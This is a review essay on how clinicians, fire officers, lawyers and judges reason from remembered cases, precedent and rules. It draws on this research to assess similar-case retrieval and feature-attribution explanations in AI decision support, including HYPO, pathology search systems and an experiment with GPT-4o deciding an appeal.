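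Thibaut and Gelaes (2006), in *Exemplar Effects in the Context of a Categorization Rule*, noticed that the two sets of new animals were not equally easy to classify. The set with twins in the same category included the perfect specimens, which had all three features of their category and would have been easier anyway. People could also classify the animals in this set by checking only the first two features in the rule. When Thibaut and Gelaes controlled for both problems, the effect disappeared among 24 undergraduates. It returned in a second experiment with new animals that looked more like their twins. Perhaps a remembered case influences people who know a good rule only when the visual match is very close. Undergraduates sorting cartoon animals are very different from dermatologists, though, and Brooks and colleagues' results with doctors don't depend on these drawings.

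Experience with past cases may also influence diagnosis through single features. *The Role Of Familiarity Of Context And Features In A Medical Diagnosis* (Young, 2009) reports teaching novices simplified rules for psychiatric diagnosis, then giving them written cases that supported two diagnoses equally well. The novices favoured the diagnosis whose symptoms were described in words they knew from training, even a day later. A textbook lists "hallucinations" as a symptom, but each patient reports a particular hallucination, and the novices gave more weight to descriptions like those they had seen before. *Influence of Familiar Features on Diagnosis* (Dore, Brooks and colleagues, 2012) also distinguishes this effect from matching a whole patient. A doctor may remember what a certain kind of rash looked like without thinking of anyone who had it. A list of similar patients would not show that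 memory, nor would a bar labelled "rash" in a feature attribution chart.

Young also argues that matching whole cases cannot fully explain how doctors diagnose. If it did, medical schools could train doctors by showing them large banks of cases and little else.

Doctors learn a great deal besides cases. Some of this knowledge may take the form of *illness scripts*, an idea that Paul Feltovich and Howard Barrows introduced in 1984. Norman describes a script as a story-like narration of a typical case of a disease. Charlin and colleagues explain in *Scripts and clinical reasoning* (2007) that scripts create expectations, which the doctor can check. For example, crushing chest pain might activate the script for a heart attack and lead the doctor to ask whether the pain spreads down the left arm. A script describes no actual patient, so showing the doctor five former patients would not reproduce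 it. A list of feature scores would not reproduce it either, because it leaves out how the signs fit together.

Causal knowledge is another part of expertise, but doctors seem to use it selectively. When researchers asked people to think aloud about written cases, experts mentioned less biomedical science than relative novices did. Henk Schmidt, a psychologist who ran several of these studies, suggested that experts still have this knowledge but keep it "encapsulated" until they need it. Norman found some support for this when expert nephrologists used far more basic science than novices on very difficult cases and were much more successful.

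Knowing why a disease produces its symptoms may also help people remember them. In an experiment by Nicole Woods, one group learned these causes and another learned how probable each symptom was. The groups did equally well at first, but after a week the group that had learned the causes was ahead by about 10 per cent. The finding matters for both kinds of explanation because doctors must supply the causal link themselves, whether they are given a similar case or a feature score.

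Evidence is mixed on whether clinicians diagnose better by comparing a case with earlier ones or by analysing its features. Kulatunga-Moruzi, Brooks and Norman (2001), in *Coordination of Analytic and Similarity-Based Processing Strategies and Expertise in Dermatological Diagnosis*, tested 12 preclinical medical students on skin disorders. The students did better when they judged by similarity to earlier cases, especially with atypical cases. Residents, by contrast, had done better with an analytic strategy of explicitly considering the clinical features.

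This is the opposite of what one would expect if doctors simply moved from rules to cases as they gained experience. The residents may already have been using similarity without being told to, so that only a deliberate look at the features added anything. Twelve students are also too few to settle the matter, and the residents appear to come from a separate experiment. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that more experienced doctors have more to gain from similar cases, and if anything it suggests the opposite.

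Norman concludes that experts have many kinds of knowledge and may draw on any of them. He thinks that reasoning by similarity works well for familiar, straightforward problems and that experts draw on a wider range of knowledge for rare and complex ones. He wrote that it was still not known how they recognise that a problem does not fit the usual pattern. This gap matters for designing explanations because doctors presumably want help most with unusual patients.

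### Fireground commanders

In *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988) interviewed 26 fire officers with an average of 23 years' experience about challenging incidents they had handled. They identified 156 points at which an officer could have chosen differently and asked how he had chosen. They asked specifically about earlier incidents that had come to mind, but found only three.

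In one of the three examples, a commander saw a billboard near the roof of a burning apartment building and remembered one that had collapsed at an earlier fire, so he ordered the crowd to move back. He used the earlier fire to recognize a single hazard, not to decide how to fight the fire. None of the three examples involved treating one fire like another.

At 127 of the 156 points, a count that seems to include the three reminders, officers recognised the situation as a familiar type and immediately saw what to do. They compared options at only 18 points and had to invent a new response at 11. Klein and colleagues based the recognition-primed decision model on this pattern. In the model, an expert matches the situation to a familiar type and takes the action that normally goes with it. A mismatch can also be informative. One officer fought a house fire without knowing that it was in the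 basement. He directed water at what appeared to be the seat of the fire, but it had little effect, and the house grew very hot and strangely quiet. He ordered his crew out without knowing why, and the floor collapsed within a minute.

Klein and colleagues think the officers had fought so many similar fires that the individual ones had merged in memory. The interviews can't establish this, because people often don't notice what influenced their judgement. The shoppers who chose the rightmost stockings didn't, and Norman, Young and Brooks think doctors probably can't observe their own matching of cases. An officer might be drawing on hundreds of past fires without being able to name one. In the generalized context model, many fairly similar memories would produce this kind of judgement, with no single case standing out.

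The interviews are better evidence of the reasons experts can give. An officer who sees a fire as an ordinary house fire gone wrong would probably not explain his decision by citing a fire from six years earlier. A description of a typical house fire and what was unusual about this one would be closer to his account. Of the cases that similar-case systems select, prototypes seem to fit such an account better than nearest neighbours.

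### When a remembered case misleads

A remembered case can lead an expert to the wrong answer. In *Influence of a Single Example on Subsequent Electrocardiogram Interpretation*, Hatala, Norman and Brooks (1999) tested this with 41 medical students and 27 family medicine residents. In the learning session, each electrocardiogram (a tracing of the heart's electrical activity) came with a short description of the patient. The test used new tracings with different correct diagnoses, but some of the patient descriptions resembled those from the learning session.

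Norman's review gives the example of a study by Hatala and colleagues. Half of the residents learned about a type of heart attack from the ECG of a 55-year-old banker, and the other half from that of an 80-year-old woman. Everyone was then tested on the ECG of a 55-year-old banker with a different problem, a block in the heart's electrical wiring. The patient's job has no bearing on which diagnosis is correct, yet residents who had seen the similar description earlier were right only 23 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for those who had not. Students were equally accurate in both conditions.

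The earlier case thus misled the residents, who knew more, rather than the students. The students may have had too little knowledge for the earlier case to interfere with. Because the researchers chose ambiguous tracings, the drop from 46 to 23 per cent is not an estimate of how often this happens in a clinic. Two decades later, Monteiro, Sherbino and colleagues (2020) introduced a new experiment in *The effect of prior experience on diagnostic reasoning* by saying it was unclear whether similar earlier cases affect rates of diagnostic error, and whether clinicians at all levels of experience are equally susceptible.

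The banker example shows why designers need to be careful about which patient details they display. A case file usually includes the patient's age, sex and occupation, which make the case easy to remember. A system that retrieved patients by these details, or displayed the details prominently, might reproduce the residents' mistake. A feature attribution would at least show that occupation had influenced the prediction, but it would not stop the doctor from remembering a similar patient of her own.

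A suggested diagnosis can also change what an expert sees. Norman and Brooks report that when an X-ray came with a standard history suggesting disease, people saw about 50 per cent more abnormal features, on normal films as well as abnormal ones. A past case with a known diagnosis may act as a similar suggestion, and so might a feature-attribution chart with a tall bar next to "shadow in the left lung". If so, a doctor's agreement with either explanation would be weaker evidence than it appears, because the explanation helped produce the agreement.

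If experts reason from similar cases, and similar cases sometimes mislead them, an explanation that matches their reasoning could reinforce the mistake. A doctor who is already thinking of the wrong past patient gains nothing from seeing three more like him. It would help her more to see a similar patient who had the other condition, or to be prompted to look again at the tracing.

Experiments in medical teaching also suggest that students who imitate experts may not get the same results. Successful diagnosticians tend to describe symptoms in standard contrasting terms, such as "recurrent" as opposed to "acute". Norman describes an experiment in which students were taught to use more of these terms and did so, but their diagnoses were about as accurate as those of the other students.

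Norman summarises two experiments in which medical students learned to diagnose skin disorders. Students told to rely on pattern recognition were as accurate as those told to identify the features carefully before deciding. In the second experiment, another group started with pattern recognition and then checked the features systematically, and its accuracy was about 10 per cent higher. An experienced doctor probably recognises patterns without help, so an explanation might be more useful if it supported the feature check.

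## How do lawyers and judges use precedent?

Lawyers cite past cases in writing, and opposing lawyers can check whether those cases support the argument. Doctors and fire officers rarely name a past case that guided their judgement, if there was one. Law therefore looks like the clearest example of experts reasoning from cases, but a past case has a different role in court than in a clinic.

The philosopher of law Grant Lamond distinguishes two kinds of authority in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* (2006). A past decision has theoretical authority if there is good reason to think it was correct, for instance because capable people made it with plenty of time and evidence. A colleague's diagnosis has at most this kind of authority. In common-law systems, such as those of England and the United States, a precedent also has practical authority,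 which means it helps determine what the law is. Later courts may have to follow it even if they think the earlier court was wrong.

### Binding precedent

A precedent settles a dispute about the law. Most court cases set no precedent because the parties dispute only what happened. In Lamond's example, a trustee wrongfully gives away property he was holding for someone else, and the recipient doesn't know about the wrong. A court might rule that anyone who receives trust property through a breach of trust, without paying for it, must give it back. Such a ruling, called the *ratio decidendi* or ratio, is the part of the decision that binds later courts.

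Judges seldom state the ratio in one sentence, so lawyers work it out from the whole judgment. In *Donoghue v Stevenson*, a woman fell ill after drinking ginger beer from an opaque bottle that contained a decomposing snail. The court held the manufacturer liable although she had no contract with it. The ruling could cover drinks, goods for human use, or anything that may injure people if made carelessly. A court's reasoning usually favours one of the possible readings.

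A later court can also *distinguish* a precedent, which means declining to follow it because the facts differ in a way that matters. Suppose another recipient of trust property also paid nothing, but then used the property as security for a loan. The court may let her keep it by making a narrower ruling that covers people who have relied on the gift to their disadvantage. It can't let her keep it merely because she acted in good faith, since the first recipient did too and still lost. Such a ruling would imply that the first court had made a mistake. Even a lower court that can't overrule a precedent may distinguish it.

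In *Why Precedent in Law (and Elsewhere) Is Not Totally (or Even Substantially) About Analogy*, the legal scholar Frederick Schauer (2008) rejects the view, common among psychologists, that using precedent is reasoning by analogy. Someone using an analogy typically picks a helpful example from several candidates to make the best decision now, whereas a judge bound by a precedent must follow the earlier decision even if she thinks another would be better. When the earlier case plainly raised the same question, she doesn't need to look for a helpful example.

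A doctor who is shown a similar past case is free to disregard it, so the case is more like an analogy than a binding precedent. The reasons for binding judges don't apply to her either. Lamond argues that treating people equally cannot justify repeating a mistake, since one person's undeserved loss is no reason for the next person to lose. He finds predictability a better justification, because many judges with different values apply the same law and people can plan their lives more easily if they can foresee the results. But a patient doesn't benefit from a misdiagnosis being predictable. Judges' practice of following precedent is therefore weak evidence that similar cases would help a pathologist.

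### Arguing by analogy

Lawyers do use analogies when no precedent covers the facts, but an analogy doesn't bind the court. If people may lawfully consent to a tattoo, for example, that strongly supports letting them consent to a decorative branding. The strength of an analogy depends on the legal issue. A knife is like a gun in a dispute about weapons but like a teaspoon in a dispute about cutlery, which fits Goodman's view of similarity.

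*Analogical Reasoning* (Sunstein, 2021) divides reasoning from precedent into five steps. An earlier case has certain characteristics, the new case shares some of them, and the law treated the earlier case in a certain way. The judge then finds a principle that explains this treatment. If the principle also covers the new case, she treats it the same way. Sunstein considers finding the principle the hardest step, but he thinks judges can often agree on a modest principle without agreeing on a deeper theory. *Bad Beginnings* (Alexander, 1996) illustrates this view with a brooch found in a window frame. English courts had awarded banknotes found in a shop to the customer who picked them up, and gold rings found in a pool to the landowner instead of the worker who discovered them. On this view, people with opposed political philosophies can agree that the brooch's finder has more in common with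 the customer than with the worker.

In Brewer's account in *Exemplary Reasoning* (1996), a lawyer who isn't sure which past cases resemble the present one guesses a rule that would sort them. She then tests the rule against the cases and the reasons that might justify it, and revises it where it fails.

One of Brewer's examples is *Mills v. Wyman*, in which a father promised to repay a stranger who had already cared for his dying son. Several earlier judges had written that a moral obligation was enough to make a promise legally enforceable. Chief Judge Parker noticed that the people in those cases had all once had a valid legal obligation that the law later cancelled, such as a debt discharged in bankruptcy. The father had never had such an obligation. Parker concluded that a moral obligation was not enough by itself, and the court did not enforce the promise. A list of the earlier cases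 would have suggested the opposite result, since they all involved a moral obligation and an enforceable promise.

Alexander doubts that any of this is a special form of reasoning. He argues that if a rule determines which similarities matter, the court is applying that rule rather than reasoning from similarity. Driving a Toyota at 65 miles per hour is "like" driving an Acura at 65, and "unlike" driving a Honda at 50, only because the speed limit is 55. He accepts that courts can follow precedents, but only insofar as they lay down rules. Alexander and Sherwin, in *Advanced Introduction to Legal Reasoning*, recognise just two methods of deciding legal disputes: deduction from rules, and ordinary moral, practical and empirical reasoning. On Brewer's account, however, a lawyer who doesn't yet know the rule needs the cases to find and test one.

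Schauer and Spellman (2017), in *Analogy, Expertise, and Experience*, agree with the sceptics that some principle must connect two cases for one to be relevant to the other. But they disagree about the psychology, because research on analogy suggests that people move directly from one case to another without consciously recalling the principle. An expert in accident law would quickly connect the ginger beer with a defective car, because the buyer can't inspect the inside of either. Most other people would see no connection, and a retrieval system that compared only the surface facts would probably miss it too.

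Schauer and Spellman found no evidence that lawyers are better than other people at analogy in general. Lawyers' advantage comes from knowing the law. In some fields, experts seem more reluctant to use analogies, perhaps because they can apply a principle directly. Schauer and Spellman cite a study of architects in which novices fixated more on the details of an example, while experts looked for abstract relationships. If this holds more widely, experts may need similar cases less than novices do, which would undermine the claim that such cases suit experts especially well.

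Past cases may still be useful to a judge who knows the principles. Emily Sherwin argues that consulting them broadens a judge's perspective and helps the judge foresee the consequences of a proposed rule, even if reasoning by analogy is not otherwise defensible. This benefit comes from seeing cases that differ from the present one, which a system that shows only the most similar cases would leave out.

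### How HYPO argues from cases

HYPO, the early program that argued from precedent, had an explicit way of deciding which similarities mattered. Kevin Ashley developed it in the 1980s for his doctorate under Edwina Rissland at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. It dealt with trade secret disputes, in which a company claims that somebody misused its confidential information. Ashley indexed the thirty cases in its database by thirteen *dimensions*.

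A dimension is a way in which a case can be stronger or weaker for one side. For example, the more outsiders a company has told about its secret, the weaker its claim. Each dimension specifies the facts required for it to apply, the fact that measures its strength, and which side benefits as that fact changes.

Suppose a bakery sues a former employee for taking a bread recipe to a competitor. She had signed a confidentiality agreement, but the bakery had also shown the recipe to outsiders. The database contains three earlier disputes, involving a brewery, a perfume maker and a paint maker. The table simplifies each dimension to a yes-or-no feature, which researchers usually call a factor.

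| | Confidentiality agreement (helps company) | Security measures (help company) | Shown to outsiders (helps employee) | Easy to work out from the product (helps employee) | Winner | Court's reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bakery | yes | no | yes | no | not yet decided | – |
| Brewery | yes | yes | yes | no | company | the agreement |
| Perfume | yes | no | yes | yes | employee | easy to work out |
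| Paint | no | no | yes | no | employee | shown to outsiders |

HYPO first identifies which dimensions apply to the new dispute, then retrieves past cases that share some of them. It ranks one case as more *on point* than another if the first shares with the new dispute every dimension that the second does, plus at least one more. The brewery and perfume cases are the most on point because they share both the agreement and the disclosure with the bakery's dispute, whereas the paint case shares only the disclosure.

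The program then builds an argument in three moves:

1. For the bakery, it cites the brewery case, where the company won despite showing its recipe to outsiders.
2. For the employee, it distinguishes that case, because the brewery had locked its recipe away and the bakery had not. It also cites the perfume case as a *counterexample*, a case that is just as on point but had the opposite result.
3. For the bakery again, it distinguishes the perfume case, because competitors could work out the perfume from the product but cannot do so with the bread.

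HYPO can also distinguish cases by degree. If the brewery had told five outsiders and the bakery had told five hundred, the program could cite the difference against the bakery. It can also invent hypothetical cases, such as one with a more extreme disclosure, to test how far an argument holds. It generates arguments for both sides rather than simply predicting a winner, because a lawyer has to prepare for the other side's arguments too.

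A simple nearest-neighbour system would instead take a vote among the same three cases. If we code each yes as 1 and each no as 0, every past case differs from the bakery's dispute in exactly one column, so all three are at a distance of 1 and the vote favours the employee by two to one. Given a list of these cases and their outcomes, the reader would still have to notice that the perfume was easy to copy and that the employee in the paint case had signed no agreement. HYPO's argument includes the differences that each side could use.

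### When a precedent forces the decision

HYPO gives both sides arguments but doesn't settle whether a judge must follow a precedent. One answer is *a fortiori* constraint, from the Latin for "with stronger reason". A court must follow a precedent if the new case is at least as strong for the side that won before. This means the new case has every factor that helped the winner in the precedent and no additional factor that helps the loser. By this test, the brewery case doesn't bind the court in the bakery's dispute, because the brewery had taken security measures and the bakery had not.

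The philosopher John Horty (2011), in *Rules and Reasons in the Theory of Precedent*, developed a version that also takes account of why the earlier court decided as it did. In this *reason model*, a decision ranks the winning reason above the factors on the other side. In symbols, it establishes

U > L

where U is the set of factors the court relied on and L is the set of all factors in the case that favoured the loser. U also outranks any smaller set taken from L, and adding more factors that favour the winner to U preserves the ranking. A later court may reach any decision that doesn't contradict the rankings already established.

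The brewery decision established that an agreement outweighs disclosure to outsiders. The bakery case contains no other factors, so the court could decide for the employee only by ranking disclosure above the agreement. This would contradict the brewery decision, so the bakery has to win. The missing security measures make no difference, because the brewery court relied on the agreement alone.

The other two precedents do not change this result. The perfume decision established that a product being easy to work out outweighs an agreement, but the bread isn't easy to work out. In the paint case, the company had no factor in its favour, so that decision can't be used to judge how much an agreement weighs. The bakery wins even though two of the three nearest cases went the other way.

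Suppose the bakery's manager had also told the employee that she could use the recipe. No precedent establishes how much this permission counts. The court could decide that permission and disclosure together outweigh the agreement, and this ranking would constrain later courts. It could instead follow the brewery decision and rank the agreement above both. The reason model thus explains how a court can distinguish a precedent without treating it as a mistake.

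Lamond describes a similar view, in which a precedent records a decision on the balance of reasons. He contrasts it with the view that precedents lay down rules, much as statutes do. If precedents were rules, he points out, lower courts would have an odd power to narrow the rules of higher courts whenever they found a suitable difference in the facts. The reasons view assumes that judges can compare the weights of reasons, which Alexander has argued is not generally possible. *AArm Wrestling*, an article comparing Horty's model with Katharina Stevens's analogical one, concludes that the best approach depends on one's goals and one's assumptions about law.

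A precedent can also be written as a small set of rules. *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (Prajescu and Confalonieri, 2025) describes a method that uses one rule for each side and a third that determines which takes priority. In the brewery case, an agreement favours the company, disclosure favours the employee, and the first rule takes priority over the second. A feature attribution might give similar information by scoring the agreement higher than the disclosure. A good legal argument from precedent therefore combines a past case with a ranking of its features. It also shows that a court with authority made this ranking, which a feature attribution cannot do.

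For a doctor, the equivalent would be a past patient, with an explanation of which shared findings matter and why the differences don't. Unlike a court, a medical system couldn't justify dismissing a difference just by citing its own earlier ruling. Prajescu and Confalonieri also warn that some systems choose contrasting examples from a similar class without examining the individual factors, and that these examples can be unexpected and confuse users.

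### Do precedents change judges' decisions?

Theories of precedent describe how judges should justify their decisions, but judges' written reasons may not reveal what influenced them. Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn tested this in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (2016). They gave about thirty US federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal in an international war-crimes case, with legal arguments focused on a single, easily understood issue. They varied a weak precedent and legally irrelevant personal characteristics that made the defendant more or less sympathetic.

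The precedent had no detectable effect on the judges' decisions, although law professors had predicted that it would matter more than the defendant's characteristics. The share of judges who upheld the conviction differed by 45 percentage points between the two defendants. In their written reasons, the judges discussed the precedent and policy but did not mention the defendant's characteristics. An AI system that learned to explain decisions from these documents would probably cite the precedent and omit the factor that mattered most in the experiment.

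The experiment had only about fifteen judges on each side of a comparison, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect of precedent. *Judges in the Lab* (Spamann, Klöhn and colleagues, 2021) reports a much larger experiment, with 299 judges from Argentina, Brazil, China, France, Germany, India and the United States. Each judge received one of three precedents, which went against the defendant, favoured him or strongly favoured him. The researchers also varied how sympathetic the defendant was and whether the documents mentioned a short, medium or long prison sentence. A computer recorded which documents the judges used.

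The precedent's effect was barely detectable. Spamann, Klöhn and colleagues estimated that it was smaller than the effects of the defendant's irrelevant characteristics and of the prison sentence mentioned in the documents. Judges' use of the documents and the kinds of reasons they wrote varied by country, but the differences did not follow the division between common-law systems and civil-law systems, such as those of France and Germany, where enacted codes are the main source of law.

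Both experiments left out much of a judge's normal work. The judges had less than an hour, acted for an unfamiliar international tribunal, and knew nobody would go to prison because of their decision. In the 2021 experiment, the precedent came from the same level of court, and a ruling from a higher court might have had more influence. Clear precedents may also have most of their effect outside the courtroom, by persuading people to settle disputes they would lose. The experiments therefore don't show that precedent has little influence on the legal system, but they suggest that a judge who cites a precedent may not have reached her decision because of it.

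In *Judge AI*, Eric Posner and Shivam Saran (2025) gave the war-crimes case to OpenAI's language model GPT-4o, varying the precedent and the defendant as Spamann and Klöhn had. The precedent strongly affected the model's decisions, but the sympathetic portrayal of the defendant did not. Law students had shown the same pattern in this experiment, while the judges had shown the opposite. Posner and Saran changed the model's instructions to try to make it decide more like the judges, but this did not work.

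GPT-4o therefore behaved more like the law professors expected judges to behave than like the judges actually did. This is a failure if the aim is to match actual judges, but most people would probably prefer a court that ignored whether the defendant was likeable, so a mismatch with experts can be an improvement. The result comes from one case and one model that newer models have surpassed, so it is not a reliable guide to how current systems would decide.

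### How judges set sentences

Sentencing offers another way to test whether judges rely on remembered cases, because a sentence is a number that researchers can try to predict with psychological models. In *Predicting Sentencing for Low-Level Crimes* (2009), Bettina von Helversen and Jörg Rieskamp compared several such models using records of minor offences such as theft and fraud. A regression model weights each feature of the offence and adds up the results, much as a feature attribution for a linear model does. An exemplar model predicts the sentence from similar past offenders. Von Helversen and Rieskamp developed the third, the mapping model.

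The mapping model counts the facts that make an offence more serious and gives them all equal weight. It then predicts the typical sentence for offences with the same count. Suppose past thieves with one such fact typically received a fine of 20 days' income, and those with two received 40. A new thief who has a previous conviction and stole something valuable has two such facts, so the model predicts a fine of 40 days' income. It makes the same prediction for a thief with any other two aggravating facts, even if the two thieves otherwise have little in common.

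The mapping model predicted the sentences best. If it also describes how people decide on sentences, neither usual kind of explanation would match their reasoning very well. A list of the most similar offenders would suggest that the details of each case mattered, while a chart of separate feature scores would suggest that each fact had its own weight. A count of the aggravating facts, shown with the usual sentence for that count, would match more closely.

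However, court records cannot establish that anyone counted in this way. Different mental processes can lead to similar sentences, and the records may leave out facts that influenced the court. Courts also handle many minor offences quickly and seldom have to resolve a disputed question of law in these cases, so the finding may not apply to appeals, where lawyers argue at length about precedents.

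### When experts expect a rule

In some legal systems, judgments don't officially rest on past cases. Lamond describes the French law of civil wrongs, which formally rested on five short articles of the civil code. A judgment had to cite at least one of them to be legally sound, and didn't mention earlier cases. Lawyers still regularly cited cases to the courts, because a vast number of decisions had interpreted those articles. A French lawyer might find past cases useful for predicting a decision but expect the decision itself to cite the code.

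Common-law judges also apply enacted rules. If a statute allows 30 days for an appeal and someone appeals on day 40, the judge can explain the refusal by citing the time limit. Citing five similar cases of missed deadlines would add little. Past cases become more useful if the statute allows late appeals for a "good reason", because the judge then needs to know what reasons other courts have accepted.

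Prajescu and Confalonieri consider rule-based explanations particularly suitable for civil-law systems. Such explanations give the condition that decided the case, whereas a reader has to infer it from examples. Knowing the condition matters to people who want to challenge a decision. They describe how the Dutch tax authorities used an algorithm to look for childcare-benefit fraud, which flagged people with dual nationality twice as often. The authorities then penalised the families and demanded repayment. A parent could not have learned from a list of similar families under suspicion which condition she had supposedly broken. An accurate feature attribution might have revealed the role of nationality, but she would still have needed the rule to show that she was entitled to the money.

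## Do models pick the cases and features that experts would pick?

A lawyer chooses which precedent to cite, but a retrieval system chooses past cases for a doctor, who might have chosen different ones. She might also have chosen different features from those that feature attribution scores highly. Researchers have compared both kinds of explanation with people's own choices, mostly on medical images, but each kind needs its own measure.

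### Measuring agreement about similar cases

Engineers usually test a retrieval system by taking a slide with a known diagnosis, retrieving the five nearest slides, and counting the search as correct if most of the five share that diagnosis. This is convenient because hospital records already contain the diagnoses. But two slides with the same diagnosis can look very different, so a system can pass while showing cases that no pathologist would choose.

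A more direct method uses *triplets*. A person sees a reference image and two candidates, and says which candidate looks more similar to the reference. The model picks the candidate closer to the reference by its own distance measure, and its triplet accuracy is the share of its choices that match the person's. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

Researchers can also ask experts to rate each retrieved case for relevance, for example from 0 to 3. They then often calculate the *normalised discounted cumulative gain* (nDCG), which gives more credit for relevant cases near the top of the list. In a common version, they divide the rating at position *i* by log₂(*i* + 1) and add up the results. They then divide this total by the total for the best possible list. Suppose a pathologist rates three retrieved slides 3, 1 and 2, in that order:

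| Position | Divide by | System's list | Same slides in the best order | Best list if the system missed another slide rated 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 1.58 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Total after dividing | | 4.63 | 4.76 | 5.89 |

If these three slides are the only ones she rated, the nDCG is 4.63 / 4.76 = 0.97. If she also gave a 3 to a slide that the system missed, the nDCG falls to 4.63 / 5.89 = 0.79. The score therefore depends on which slides she rated. It also depends on how generous she is, because every system gets a perfect score if she rates every slide 3.

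Disagreement between experts limits how well any model can do. Suppose that for every triplet, 80 per cent of pathologists would choose one candidate and 20 per cent the other. A model that always makes the majority choice will agree with a randomly selected pathologist 80 per cent of the time, and no model can do better. Two pathologists will agree with each other less often, in 0.8² + 0.2² = 68 per cent of cases. A triplet accuracy of 75 per cent would be close to the maximum here, but it would be mediocre if experts nearly always agreed. The studies below do not report how often experts choose the same case, so their scores are hard to interpret.

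### Training a model on people's similarity judgements

A network trained only to classify images arranges them in whatever way best separates the classes, so the images it places closest together may not look similar to a person. Liu, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Human-Compatible Representations for Case-Based Decision Support*, tried to fix this by training a network on both correct labels and people's similarity judgments about triplets of images. The judgments came from crowdworkers who were not experts. Eighty judged 4,000 triplets of butterflies and moths, and another hundred judged 2,000 triplets of chest X-rays showing either normal lungs or pneumonia.

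The network learns by minimising a combined loss:

λ × classification loss + (1 − λ) × triplet loss

where the triplet loss for one judgement is

max(distance to chosen image − distance to rejected image + 1, 0)

Liu and colleagues set λ to 0.5, so both parts of the loss count equally. If the chosen image is 3 away from the reference and the rejected one is 2 away, the triplet loss is 3 − 2 + 1 = 2. Training moves the images until the chosen one is closer to the reference than the rejected one by at least 1, which brings the triplet loss to zero. In effect, people's judgements change how much each visual feature counts towards similarity.

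People sometimes judged an image from the wrong class to be more similar than one from the right class. Liu and colleagues tried removing these triplets, which made up 16 per cent of the butterfly judgements and 21 per cent of the X-ray ones. The network they used in the butterfly experiment was trained without them, so it learned only from judgements that agreed with the correct labels. The remaining triplets may therefore have been just another way of giving it the labels.

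They checked this with pictures of fictional insects and a simulated viewer. Training on triplets derived from the labels alone made the retrieved cases less useful than ordinary training did. Triplets that compared two insects of the same class, and so carried no information about labels, worked as well as the filtered ones. At least in the simulation, similarity judgements added information that the labels did not contain.

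New crowdworkers then classified images with the help of one example from each class. They did not see the model's prediction. The table gives the percentage they classified correctly, depending on how the system chose the examples:

| Images | Nearest, trained on labels and triplets | Nearest, trained on labels only | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Butterflies and moths | 95.3 | 60.5 | 77.5 |
| Chest X-rays | 79.1 | 63.8 | 65.9 |

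On butterflies and moths, examples chosen by the ordinary classifier were worse than random ones, although the classifier was 97.5 per cent accurate, so even a very accurate model can evidently choose examples that mislead people.

The gains may not have come from a closer match with human similarity judgements. On butterflies, triplet accuracy rose from 63 to 71 per cent, but when people compared the nearest examples directly, they judged the new network's choice more similar only 53 per cent of the time. On X-rays, the new networks had triplet accuracies of 56 to 60 per cent, against 57 to 59 for the ordinary ones, and people had no significant preference between their examples. Yet the X-ray examples raised accuracy by 15 percentage points. The direct comparisons covered only examples from the predicted class, so the examples from the other class may have improved more, as they did in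 a simulation with butterflies and moths.

Matching a person's sense of similarity also helps less if the person pays attention to irrelevant features. In the insect pictures, head and body size determined the class, while tail length and texture were irrelevant. A simulated viewer who noticed only tails and texture reached 76 per cent accuracy with the new network's examples and 75 per cent with the ordinary network's. A simulated viewer who gave all four features equal weight reached 100 and 93 per cent. Experts presumably pay more attention to relevant features than crowdworkers do. Liu and colleagues expect their method to help experts too, but they have not tested it with any.

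### Pathologists' ratings of retrieved slides

Pathology has more evidence from experts. Early search engines for tissue slides selected material very differently from a pathologist. *Yottixel* (Kalra, Choi and colleagues, 2019) describes an engine that divides a slide into nine regions by colour and keeps a small random share of the patches from each, such as 5 per cent. Kalra and colleagues acknowledge that the colour regions may not be strictly relevant to pathology, though they report good agreement between the engine's ordering and human observers' judgements.

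Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate and Scalable Multimodal Pathology Retrieval via Attentive Vision-Language Alignment*, instead used pathologists' reports to train a system called PathSearch. They paired 6,926 slides with summaries of their reports and trained the system to place each slide's embedding close to that of its own report. To compare two slides, PathSearch combines the distance between their embeddings with a finer comparison of local tissue patterns.

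Four pathologists from three medical centres, with 3 to 16 years of experience, rated the relevance of slides retrieved for 50 query slides, 25 of liver cancers and 25 of lymph nodes that might contain spreading breast cancer. PathSearch had an average nDCG (100 is perfect) of 93.4 for the liver slides and 83.4 for the lymph nodes. The best of three other systems scored 91.4 and 79.0.

The ratings also indirectly indicate how far experts agree. On both tasks, all four pathologists' ratings put PathSearch first and the same system second, which suggests that they share some standard of relevance. But these are averages over 25 queries, so the pathologists could still have disagreed about many individual slides. PathSearch's score for the lymph nodes ranged from 77 with one pathologist's ratings to 94 with another's, which may reflect real disagreement about similarity or only that one of them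 rated more generously.

The same four pathologists diagnosed all 50 slides without help and then, a month later, with five slides that PathSearch had retrieved for each one. Their mean accuracy in grading liver cancer rose from 0.51 to 0.81, an average of between seven and eight more correct slides out of 25. All four improved, including the most experienced, whose accuracy rose from 0.56 to 0.88. On the lymph nodes, mean accuracy rose only from 0.85 to 0.91, and one pathologist got one more slide wrong than before while becoming more confident.

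The gains on the harder task are large, but they come from very few people and slides. Everyone first diagnosed the slides without help, and nobody diagnosed them a second time without it, so some or all of the gains may come from the second look rather than the retrieved cases. The study also had no group that saw feature attributions. If the retrieved slides came with their grades, the pathologists may have copied the most common grade, which they could do even if the slides didn't resemble cases they would have chosen themselves.

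The pathologists also agreed with one another more often when they used PathSearch. Wang and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa (0 is chance level, 1 is perfect), which rose from 0.20 to 0.54 for liver cancer and from 0.47 to 0.71 for the lymph nodes. Some increase is to be expected when four people see the same five reference slides, so the higher agreement doesn't show that they would have searched for the same slides.

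### What counts as similar changes during a diagnosis

Even a single pathologist's idea of which cases are similar may change. *Human-Centered Tools for Coping with Imperfect Algorithms During Medical Decision-Making* (Cai, Reif and colleagues, 2019) describes an image search tool designed with three pathologists over several months. One said they might be interested in inflammation at one moment and want the system to ignore it the next. The pathologists also wanted to see similar images with different diagnoses, to make sure they had not missed a possibility. One called this a safety net and asked, "what else could this look like?"

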